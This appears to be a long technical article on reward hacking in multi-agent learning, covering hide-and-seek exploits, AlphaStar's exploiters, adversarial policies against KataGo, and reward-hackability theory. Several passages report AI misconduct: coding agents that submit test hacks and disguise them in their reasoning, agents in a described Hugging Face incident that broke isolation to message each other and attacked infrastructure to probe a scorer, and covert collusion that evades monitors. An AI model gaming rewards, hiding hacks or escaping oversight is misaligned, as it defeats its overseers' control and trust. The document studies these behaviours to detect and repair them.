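Hu and colleagues also asked a model to combine four candidates, one from the source and three from clean coders, into a final submission. The source's candidate had always passed the flawed tests. When none of the clean candidates had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 23.1% of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. When at least one clean candidate had passed, the rate was below 1% for every model.

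Asking coders whether their own work actually solved the problem lowered the rate of hacks for every model tested, though most still produced some. A separate code reviewer blocked most hacks, and several reviewers let through none or almost none when they could return work for revision, but these reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Telling reviewers that a submission had passed the tests made most of them more likely to accept a hack.

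Rejecting good work also helps hacks spread, because it removes submissions that would have diluted them. Review multiplies R by the acceptance rate for hacks and divides it by the acceptance rate for other passing submissions. Suppose R is 3.4 and a reviewer accepts 20% of hacks. If it accepts 90% of the other submissions, R falls to about 0.76 and the hacks decline. If it accepts only 50% of them, R is 1.36 and the hacks still grow.

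All these experiments used Python problems and a few known weaknesses, and the reviews covered only teams in which the source wrote plans for a coder. Projects in which agents build on the same code for months might give hacks more time to spread or reviewers more chances to remove them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved agents that had the same weights and exchanged information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model responsible was an internal research model.

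OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

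Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR instead concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted, but wrongly expected it to check how they had got them. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and acknowledges this may have introduced errors.

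OpenAI's review of its earlier training found that the main model had received rewards for cheating and for probing systems outside its task. Cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the model. Agents also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced this too. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the main model, so they probably had similar tendencies before they read any messages.

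These findings make it plausible that training rewards contributed to the attack, but they don't establish how much. METR's investigation did not cover training. The impossible tasks, the long time the agents had to work on them and the messages from other agents may also have contributed. The agents' instructions mattered too. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and software.

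Some behaviour is also hard to attribute to an agent's reward for its own task. METR found agents that risked failing their tasks to gather information for other agents, although some of those taking the risk had little chance of succeeding anyway. To separate the effect of the rewards from other causes, researchers would have to train the same model without rewarding cheating, then give it the same tasks.

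## Detecting an exploit during training

An exploit is easier to contain before other agents copy it or adapt to it, so designers look for signs of one during training. Most already watch a graph of average reward, but it doesn't detect exploits reliably when several agents are learning.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* points out that reward alone may not reveal whether agents are improving evenly or have stopped improving. Suppose the seekers in hide-and-seek can see a hider half the time, so both teams average 0. The hiders then learn to build forts, the seekers learn to climb in with ramps, and the seekers again see a hider half the time. Both teams now play quite differently, but their average reward is back at 0. A falling reward curve can also mislead. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock boxes to stop the seekers from surfing on them, so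 anyone watching only the reward would have missed the new defence.

A sudden rise in a team's reward could mean that the team has learned a skill or found an exploit. It could also mean that the team's opponents have become worse or that the program that records the results has a bug. Telling these causes apart takes several checks.

### What each check can show

Watching recorded episodes can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, but rare behaviour is easy to miss. If an exploit appears in one episode in 100, someone who watches 50 random recordings has a 61% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 recordings. Starting with the episodes that had the highest returns helps, since a successful exploit should be among them. Baker and colleagues expect watching for exploits to become impractical as environments grow.

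Counting events takes less work because a program can do it for every episode. In hide-and-seek, the researchers recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved and how many of each the agents had locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole round.

| New strategy | Change in the counts |
|---|---|
| Fort building | Hiders moved and locked boxes much more during preparation |
| Ramp use | Ramps moved further after preparation |
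| Box surfing | Boxes moved slightly further after preparation |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked more boxes during preparation |

The strangest strategy, in which seekers rode on top of boxes, only slightly changed the measured box movement. Dragging a box eight metres gives the same measurement as riding it eight metres. Counting the steps a seeker spent moving on top of a box would have distinguished the two, but a designer would be unlikely to think of that before seeing the behaviour.

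Ratings compare an agent with other policies, including its own past versions. In the Elo system, a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%. A rising rating is better evidence of progress than rising reward, but an exploit that wins matches raises the rating as much as a skill does. A single rating also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

This problem appeared in the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of choosing AlphaStar's training opponents, using one map and one type of match. The last column gives the win rate against the most difficult past version, averaged over training.

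| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The first and last agents are only 21 rating points apart, which predicts a score of 53% for the higher-rated one. Yet the agent trained only against its current version could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. A designer can see this by recording the results against each past version separately, but not from an overall rating.

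Tests on separate tasks measure whether agents can use an ability outside the game. Baker and colleagues tested their agents on five tasks, with some further training on each. On three of the tasks, including locking a box and returning to the starting point, agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than both untrained agents and agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than untrained agents, although hiders build shelters in the game.

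The researchers also compared policies from each of the six stages. The policy from the last stage was 20% better than the one from the first at locking a box and returning, but scores on the building tasks had little relation to the stage. These tests could therefore miss a major change in strategy, and they weren't designed to show whether a strategy depends on a flaw.

For coding agents, the equivalent is hidden tests, which are similar to the strict evaluator described earlier. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for single-agent reward hacking, includes cases where an agent passed the hidden tests without solving the problem.

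Plotting the task reward separately also helps when the designer has added shaping rewards. If an agent's total reward rises from 12 to 20 per episode while its task reward falls from 6 to 3, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task. But this check can't reveal an exploit of the task reward itself, such as box surfing, which raised the seekers' task reward.

Finally, designers can repeat training with different random seeds, which change the starting network and the chance events. If a strategy appears in every run, the environment probably rewards it consistently. Its absence from three runs is weak evidence, because a strategy that emerges in 40% of runs would be absent from all three about 22% of the time. Averaging the runs can also hide a sudden change, because jumps at different times combine into a gradual slope. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out a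 bug in the recording program, since every run uses the same program.

### Measuring exploitability

All these checks use opponents or tests that already exist. A policy may have a weakness that none of them happens to reveal. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is the most an opponent could gain by playing a best response to it:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average reward of an opponent that plays π′ against π, and the maximum is over all possible π′. The value v is the opponent's average reward when both sides play optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0.

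Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The table shows the results against it for an opponent who always plays the same move.

| Opponent's move | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

An opponent that mixes its moves gets a weighted average of the last column, so it can't do better than 0.25, which is the policy's exploitability. The agent averages 0 against a copy of itself, so its self-play reward doesn't reveal the weakness. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

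In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats the first agent but loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. An opponent can therefore expose a weakness without being a strong player.

Larger games have too many situations for a program to calculate the exact best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained an opponent by reinforcement learning and search. In small games, the opponent's gain converged to the true exploitability. In large ones, opponents trained this way learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one trained with AlphaZero, a method for learning board games. The trained opponent's gain is only a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist. A search that tried only rock and scissors against the first agent above would find a gain of 0 and miss the problem.

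### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar's designers made this search part of training. For each of StarCraft's three races, or sides, they trained a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. They regularly added frozen copies of all these agents to a league, which grew to almost 900 policies over 44 days.

A main exploiter is trained to beat the current main agents. According to Vinyals and colleagues, an exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games also practises against earlier versions of those agents that are close to its own level, because an agent that nearly always loses learns little. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the program saves a copy and resets the exploiter to a policy that imitates human players. The exploiter then starts searching for a weakness again.

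League exploiters play against every saved policy to find strategies that no policy in the league can beat. The program saves them under the same 70% rule and resets them a quarter of the time.

The main agents then have to learn to counter the strategies the exploiters found. If their opponents were chosen evenly from 900 policies, they would meet any particular exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing to it would barely affect their overall win rate. The program therefore favours opponents that often beat them. In the simplest version of its formula, the chance of choosing an opponent is proportional to 1 minus the agent's win rate against it. An agent with win rates of 90%, 50% and 10% against three opponents would play them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of these games.

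In the simplified test, the main agents were rated 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. A separate measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% to 62% across the same three setups.

In the full run, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. AlphaStar also reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it over many games. The researchers note that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable it was.

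### Adversarial policies

Trained opponents can also find weaknesses in agents whose training is finished. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the simulated wrestlers and other competitors that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They kept each victim's policy fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary could play against the victim but had no access to its network.

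In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, which then won 99% of games. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner perform worse. Seeing the adversary's body was evidently disrupting the runner's policy. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to disrupt it, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games.

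The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the match. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring and won 88% of games against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, which was worse than normal opponents did. The attack was also much less successful when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when they observe more joints that the adversary can control.

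These adversaries exploited the victims' policies rather than a bug in the simulator. A designer who uses the method to look for bugs still has to watch how the adversary wins.

### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search shows only that one learning method, with a certain amount of training, did not find a way to beat one version of a policy. A longer search or a different starting point might succeed. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of a seven-player board game, the length of the search also affected comparisons between agents. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one that imitated human players when the opponents made limited searches, but the difference was less clear against the best opponents found.

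The result may not apply to later versions either. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary, that adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary, which lay down and tripped the runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. Attackers have since also beaten Go programs that had added defences.

A policy with low exploitability can also still use an exploit, because exploitability measures whether an opponent can beat the policy, while the designer may object to how it wins. In the food-protection game, for example, a new seeker trained against hiders that had perfected the trap would gain nothing. In a mixed-motive game, agents may even exploit the scoring together, in which case none of them would score higher by stopping.

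### Detectors for language-model agents

Designers can also check the reasoning that language models often write out before they act, but it isn't a reliable record. Hu and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that accompanied their coding agents' confirmed hacks. The two Qwen models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time, and Llama and Gemma nearly always did. The smaller Qwen model could identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

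Other methods detect exploits from activity inside the networks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sets up a game between two models. A "Hacker" learns to get high scores from a reward model, a network that scores answers, and an "Auditor" learns to detect when the Hacker is exploiting the reward model. Good answers and hacks can both score highly, so the Auditor examines the reward model's internal activity instead of its scores.

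The most detailed error rates for groups of agents come from work on secret collusion, in which agents coordinate against their operators' wishes. Collusion differs from reward hacking, but agents that exploit a scoring rule together could be just as hard to detect from their messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input, on committee discussions. They then tested the probes on blackjack games in which agents used hidden signals to share information about the cards.

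Their best methods reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random case of collusion higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even when given examples. The probes were less reliable when agents colluded without being told to. In one such environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes.

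Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a flaw in this kind of test. All the colluders had been told to collude and none of the honest agents had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers added agents that received the instruction but refused, the probe from Rose and colleagues' benchmark could not distinguish them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained to separate the two groups reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

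Agents then received identical instructions and could choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. When set to raise false alarms in 1% of episodes without collusion, it caught 45% of attempts. The best method that used only the agents' public positions caught 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret goal.

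Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when collusion is rare. If 50 of 10,000 episodes involve collusion, this probe would catch about 22 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine.

Agents usually learn exploits in training without being instructed to. In the closest test of this case, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights, and their probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995, but the probes may partly have detected other traces of that training. These agents also did not discover the goal themselves, unlike agents that find an exploit.

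### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the seekers' average reward in a hide-and-seek run suddenly rises from −0.6 to −0.1. The designer runs further tests using copies of both teams saved before the rise. The table gives the share of scored steps in which a seeker could see a hider.

| Test | Old seekers | New seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Training log, against the hiders of the time | 20% | 45% |
| Same rounds, recalculated from recorded positions | 20% | 44% |
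| Both against the old hiders | 20% | 52% |
| Both against the old hiders, with no pushing in mid-air | 19% | 22% |

The recalculation, done with a separate program, nearly matches the log, so a measurement fault is unlikely. If it had given 21% for the new seekers, the designer would have needed to find out whether the error was only in the log or in the reward itself. Only an error in the reward could have influenced training, and seekers that had learned to trigger it would be exploiting the scoring.

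The new seekers also do much better than the old ones against the same hiders, so the rise is not just due to the hiders becoming worse at hiding.

The counts show boxes moving further after preparation, while ramps move no more than before. In recordings of the rounds with the highest rewards, seekers travel on top of boxes. Since box surfing relies on pushing in mid-air, the designer turns that ability off without retraining either team. The old seekers are hardly affected, so the change hasn't disrupted ordinary play. The new seekers' advantage falls from 32 percentage points to 3.

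About nine tenths of the improvement depends on the seekers' ability to surf. Surfing is an exploit if the agents are supposed to move as real bodies would. If the new seekers had still seen a hider in 50% of steps without surfing, the designer could have ruled it out as the main cause and looked for a new skill, such as better teamwork, or for a different flaw.

Two other runs with different seeds show no surfing, but this doesn't change the diagnosis because the seekers in those runs may not have found it yet.

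## Closing an exploit, and why another can open

After a designer finds and removes the source of an exploit, the agents learn whatever earns the most reward under the new conditions, which may be another exploit. A small game shows how this happens.

One hider plays against one seeker, and whatever one gains the other loses. The hider can build a fort, run off the map, or carry a box as a shield. The seeker can chase the hider or use a ramp to climb over obstacles. The table gives the hider's reward.

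| Hider's strategy | Seeker chases | Seeker uses a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | 6 | −2 |
| Running off the map | 5 | 5 |
| Moving shield | 1 | 3 |

The designer wants to see forts and regards the other two strategies as exploits.

Running off earns the hider 5 whatever the seeker does. A fort earns more against a seeker that only chases, but if the seeker uses the ramp at least one time in eight, the fort's average is 5 or less. So the hider can't be sure of more than 5, and it always runs off. The shield never earns more than 3, so the hider never uses it, and the designer may not know it works.

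Now the designer adds a penalty of 10 for running off. This strategy now earns −5, which is worse than the fort's worst result, so the hider gives it up. If the hider always built a fort, the seeker would always use the ramp and the hider would get −2. If it always used the shield, the seeker would always chase and the hider would get 1. It can do better by mixing the two. If it builds a fort with probability p, its average reward is:

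- against chasing: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p
- against the ramp: −2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 5p

The seeker will choose whichever response gives the hider the lower payoff, so the hider does best when the two payoffs are equal. Both are 2 at p = 0.2. The seeker can hold the hider to 2 by chasing half the time and using the ramp half the time. The penalty has removed one exploit, but the hider now uses another, the shield, 80% of the time and builds a fort the other 20%.

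A larger penalty wouldn't have helped. Running off was worth 5 and the rest of the game is worth 2, so any penalty above 3 leads to the same mix.

If the designer also subtracts 10 from the hider's reward for using the shield, the shield yields −9 or −7. The fort is then the hider's best choice against either seeker strategy, so the hider always builds one. The seeker then always uses the ramp, and the hider gets −2.

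A smaller penalty on the shield would have changed the seeker's behavior but not the hider's. With a penalty of 3, the shield earns −2 against chasing and 0 against the ramp. The same calculation again gives p = 0.2, so the hider uses the shield exactly as often as before, although its average reward drops from 2 to −0.4. The seeker uses the ramp 80% of the time instead of 50%. The hider gives up the shield only when the penalty exceeds 5. A designer who watched only the hider while slowly raising the penalty would see no change in its behavior until that point.

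Closing the two exploits also lowers the reward a new one needs to be useful to the hider. At first, a strategy with a fixed reward had to earn more than 5. After the first penalty it had to earn more than 2, and after the second, more than −2. Suppose the hider could also jam the ramp into a wall, which earns 0 against either seeker strategy. It would have no reason to do this in the first two versions of the game, but it would always do it in the third.

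In a zero-sum game, removing some of a player's options cannot raise the reward that player can guarantee, so a designer who only penalises the hider can only lower this threshold. In a mixed-motive game, removing options can raise rewards. For example, if the designer of a prisoner's dilemma makes defection impossible, each agent's reward rises from 1 to 3.

The designer can also raise the threshold by making the intended strategy work better. If the hider could lock the ramp so that a fort earned 6 against either seeker strategy, it would build forts without any penalties, and a new exploit would have to earn more than 6.

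### Four reasons a new exploit appears

The shield was available from the start, and the first penalty only made it the best remaining alternative to the fort. When a new strategy appears for this reason, it also works in the game without the penalty.

An opponent's response can also make an old strategy more valuable. Suppose that while the hider was running off, the seeker chased three quarters of the time. Immediately after the first penalty, a fort would earn 4 on average and the shield 1.5, so the hider would start building forts. The seeker would then learn to use the ramp more, and the fort would earn less and the shield more until the hider started using the shield. A designer who checked the agents before the seeker adapted would conclude too early that the penalty had worked.

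A penalty also needs a precise definition of what it covers, and agents may learn to stay just outside that definition, as the hiders did in the food-protection game and high earners did in the tax simulation. The designer can check for this by changing where the penalty starts. For example, a hider that has learned to stay one metre inside the boundary should move inwards when the boundary does.

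Finally, agents can exploit the new term itself. If the small game stays zero-sum, the seeker receives the 10 points the hider loses for leaving the map. A seeker that can push the hider over the line then gets 5, compared with −5 before the penalty and 2 for climbing into a fort, so it has a reason to cause the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent. Penalising the hider without rewarding the seeker would avoid this.

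### Ramps that the hiders could not lock

In the main game of OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, hiders protected their forts by dragging the ramps away and locking them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also describes a simpler version with one fixed room in a corner, one or two doorways, two boxes and one ramp. Agents in this version could lock the boxes but not the ramp, yet the hiders still managed to protect their room.

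Hiders first learned to block the doorways with the boxes, and seekers then learned to drag the ramp to the outside wall and climb in. The hiders responded by learning to pull the ramp into the room before they blocked the doorways. Moving it to a distant spot would not have helped them much, because the seekers could have fetched it. In one recorded round, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

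The designers built this version to illustrate the strategies, not to repair anything, and it differs from the main game in several ways. Still, removing the lock might not be enough to stop hiders from disabling ramps, because their incentive was to keep ramps from the seekers, and locking was only one way to do that.

### Repairing a Go program

Experiments on the board game Go provide the most detailed record of repairs and new exploits. Two players take turns placing stones and can capture a group by surrounding it. The game ends when both players pass. KataGo, a free program that learned through self-play, is far stronger than any human.

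Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, kept KataGo's policy fixed and trained attackers against it. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

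The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. The rule hardly weakened KataGo's ordinary play, as the repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version, it found the "cyclic" attack, in which it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually predicted a win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired version when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" (a measure of how much it searches) per move. Yet the attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

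Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker on KataGo without the new rule, and it won 97.3% of games at the same level of search, so the repair did not create the weakness. The first attack was easier to find, and the researchers discovered the second only after blocking the first. Training the cyclic attacker took about 109 times as much computing power as training the first, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers also trained the cyclic attacker against versions of KataGo that searched.

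KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a version using just 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's practice positions. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's neural network, which detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives the win rates of new attackers trained against each defence.

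| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
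| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from capturing one back. The researchers found this attack by starting from an early, less specialised attacker. Most of the other attacks were variations of the cyclic one. People can easily see what these variations have in common, but KataGo seems to have learned to resist particular examples without learning the general idea.

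The defences did make attacks harder. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the researchers' institute, FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. However, the gift attack needed only 6% as much computing power as its victim, and the long-ring attack less than 5%.

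For these defences, the researchers changed KataGo's practice games or its network, but KataGo was still training to win. The experiments show what happens when a defence makes one strategy less successful and a learner keeps looking for others, as also happens to the hider in the small game. Because the reward stayed the same, they don't show how agents respond to a penalty.

The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer and a reinforcement-learning agent that tries to fool it. After the researchers retrained the network to resist attacks, successful attacks on its main weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a different weak point and used it for most of its successful attacks. The network's accuracy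 on ordinary data also fell slightly, from about 96% to 94.5%.

### When one reward can stand in for another

A designer might hope to end the cycle by finding a reward that agents can't exploit at all, even if it leaves out some details of the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is rarely possible under a strict definition. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In symbols, some policies π and π′ satisfy

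J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the measured reward can never lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the measured reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the reverse. If the measured reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

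The result changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing the rest of the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy's measured and true rewards are both 0.5. The second has a measured reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the measured reward ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose the set of possible policies includes some policy and every small variation in its action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically, or when at least one of them gives every policy the same return and so provides no guidance. Potential-based shaping belongs to the first case because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's return.

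The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start of an episode and stick to it. Suppose two useful rewards never disagree, so some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. For any third policy, some mixture of the best and the worst has the same return as that policy under the first reward, and some mixture matches it under the second. If the two mixtures have different proportions, take a mixture halfway between them. One reward ranks the third policy above this halfway mixture and the other ranks it below, which contradicts the assumption. The proportions must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

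The problem remains even if we consider only policies with close to the highest measured reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the agent must choose from a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is always a useful reward that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a single agent in a fixed environment. With several learners, it applies to each agent only while the others' policies stay fixed.

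The small game shows that a hackable reward may matter little in practice. Suppose the true objective is the share of rounds with a fort, and the seeker always uses the ramp. After both penalties, a hider that builds a fort 10% of the time and otherwise uses the shield gets −6.5. A hider that always runs off gets −5, although it never builds a fort. The reward is therefore still hackable, even though the best policy under it is what the designer wants. A learner might move from the first of these policies to the second during training, but it would have no incentive to stay there, because always building a fort gets a higher reward.

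Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition. It starts with a base policy under which the measured and true rewards tend to rise together, and counts the measured reward as hackable if optimizing it makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If designers optimize the measured reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, the improvement in the true reward has a provable lower bound. Designers can therefore use an imperfect reward, but they need a reasonable policy to start from.

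### Exploiting a sum of rewards

Designers often respond to unwanted behaviour by adding another reward. For example, if a language model's answers are too long, they might add a reward for brevity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) shows that models can exploit the combination of rewards even when each one measures something the designer wants.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 if the answer is short. If it tries to solve the problem, its answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, for an average reward of 1.01. If it just guesses, its answer is always short and is correct 10% of the time, for an average of 1.1. Guessing earns more because the model can give a short answer more reliably than a correct one.

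Li and colleagues prove that this leads to guessing in a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards. Regardless of the model's initial strategy, the result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards equally and gives credit for achieving just one, provided the second is easier to obtain. The proof follows the average effect of each training update, so it leaves out the chance variation in real training. It also doesn't show that guessing is wrong, since a designer who valued correctness and brevity equally would prefer it here.

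The researchers then trained language models on maths problems. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

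When the two rewards were added together, the model learned to write only a guess. In another test, the second reward was for negative answers, and nearly all the model's answers became negative, even though negative answers were correct on only about 5% of the problems. When the researchers rewarded models for writing programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, the models learned to write programs that exited immediately without solving anything.

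Giving the second reward a smaller weight isn't a reliable solution. The training method scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If none of eight answers is correct and only one is short, the short answer scores about 2.6 standard deviations above average whether brevity is worth 0.5 or 0.1, because the division cancels the weight. In the test with negative answers, a smaller model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, though this took longer at smaller weights. With the 4-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight to 0.1 avoided the problem.

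The method in the table's last row gives no reward for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long answer and 1 for a correct short one. To choose which reward should have priority, Li and colleagues briefly train the model on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least. They reason that large changes may indicate a shortcut. This procedure picked correctness in all their tests, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a reward matches the true objective. If the correctness check has a flaw, making the other reward depend on it won't help.

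These experiments trained one model at a time and used second rewards the researchers invented for the purpose. In a multi-agent game, the same imbalance could arise whenever a bonus is easier to earn than the task reward, and opponents could make it worse. For example, once the seekers learn to break into forts, a bonus for tidy building becomes easier for hiders to earn than the task reward.

### Choosing a repair

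Different repairs move the costs to different places.

| Repair | What it requires | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Reliable detection of the behaviour | Makes less rewarding exploits worth using |
| Rule change | A rule that separates the exploit from useful behaviour | Removes legitimate strategies too |
| Physics repair | Work on the simulator, and often slower simulation | Changes how every agent moves |
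| Randomization | More varied environments and longer training | Gives agents more strategies to discover |
| Different objective | A better measure or a trusted starting policy | Adds a new measure to exploit, or limits improvement |

A penalty is usually the quickest fix to try and the easiest to undo. With language models, designers must also be careful about what the penalty detects. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which penalising models for disclosing their hacks taught them to hide the evidence. Instructing a model not to use a hack is weaker than a penalty. When Hu and colleagues told coding models not to use known tricks, the models still learned to use them, though later in training and less often.

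A rule change avoids the problem of detection, but another exploit may still take over. In the small game, a wall around the map would have the same effect as the first penalty, and the hider would use its shield 80% of the time. Strengthening the fort would be better because it would make the intended strategy more rewarding.

To stop box surfing, a designer could change the physics so that agents can push themselves only while touching the floor. This would also prevent them from steering in mid-air when they jump from a ramp, which is part of a legitimate strategy. A narrower fix could cancel the push only when an agent is holding the box it is standing on. That would preserve the jumps but leave any other exploit that depends on pushing in mid-air. Shorter time steps might prevent exploits that depend on overlapping objects, but halving the time step roughly doubles the simulation's computation.

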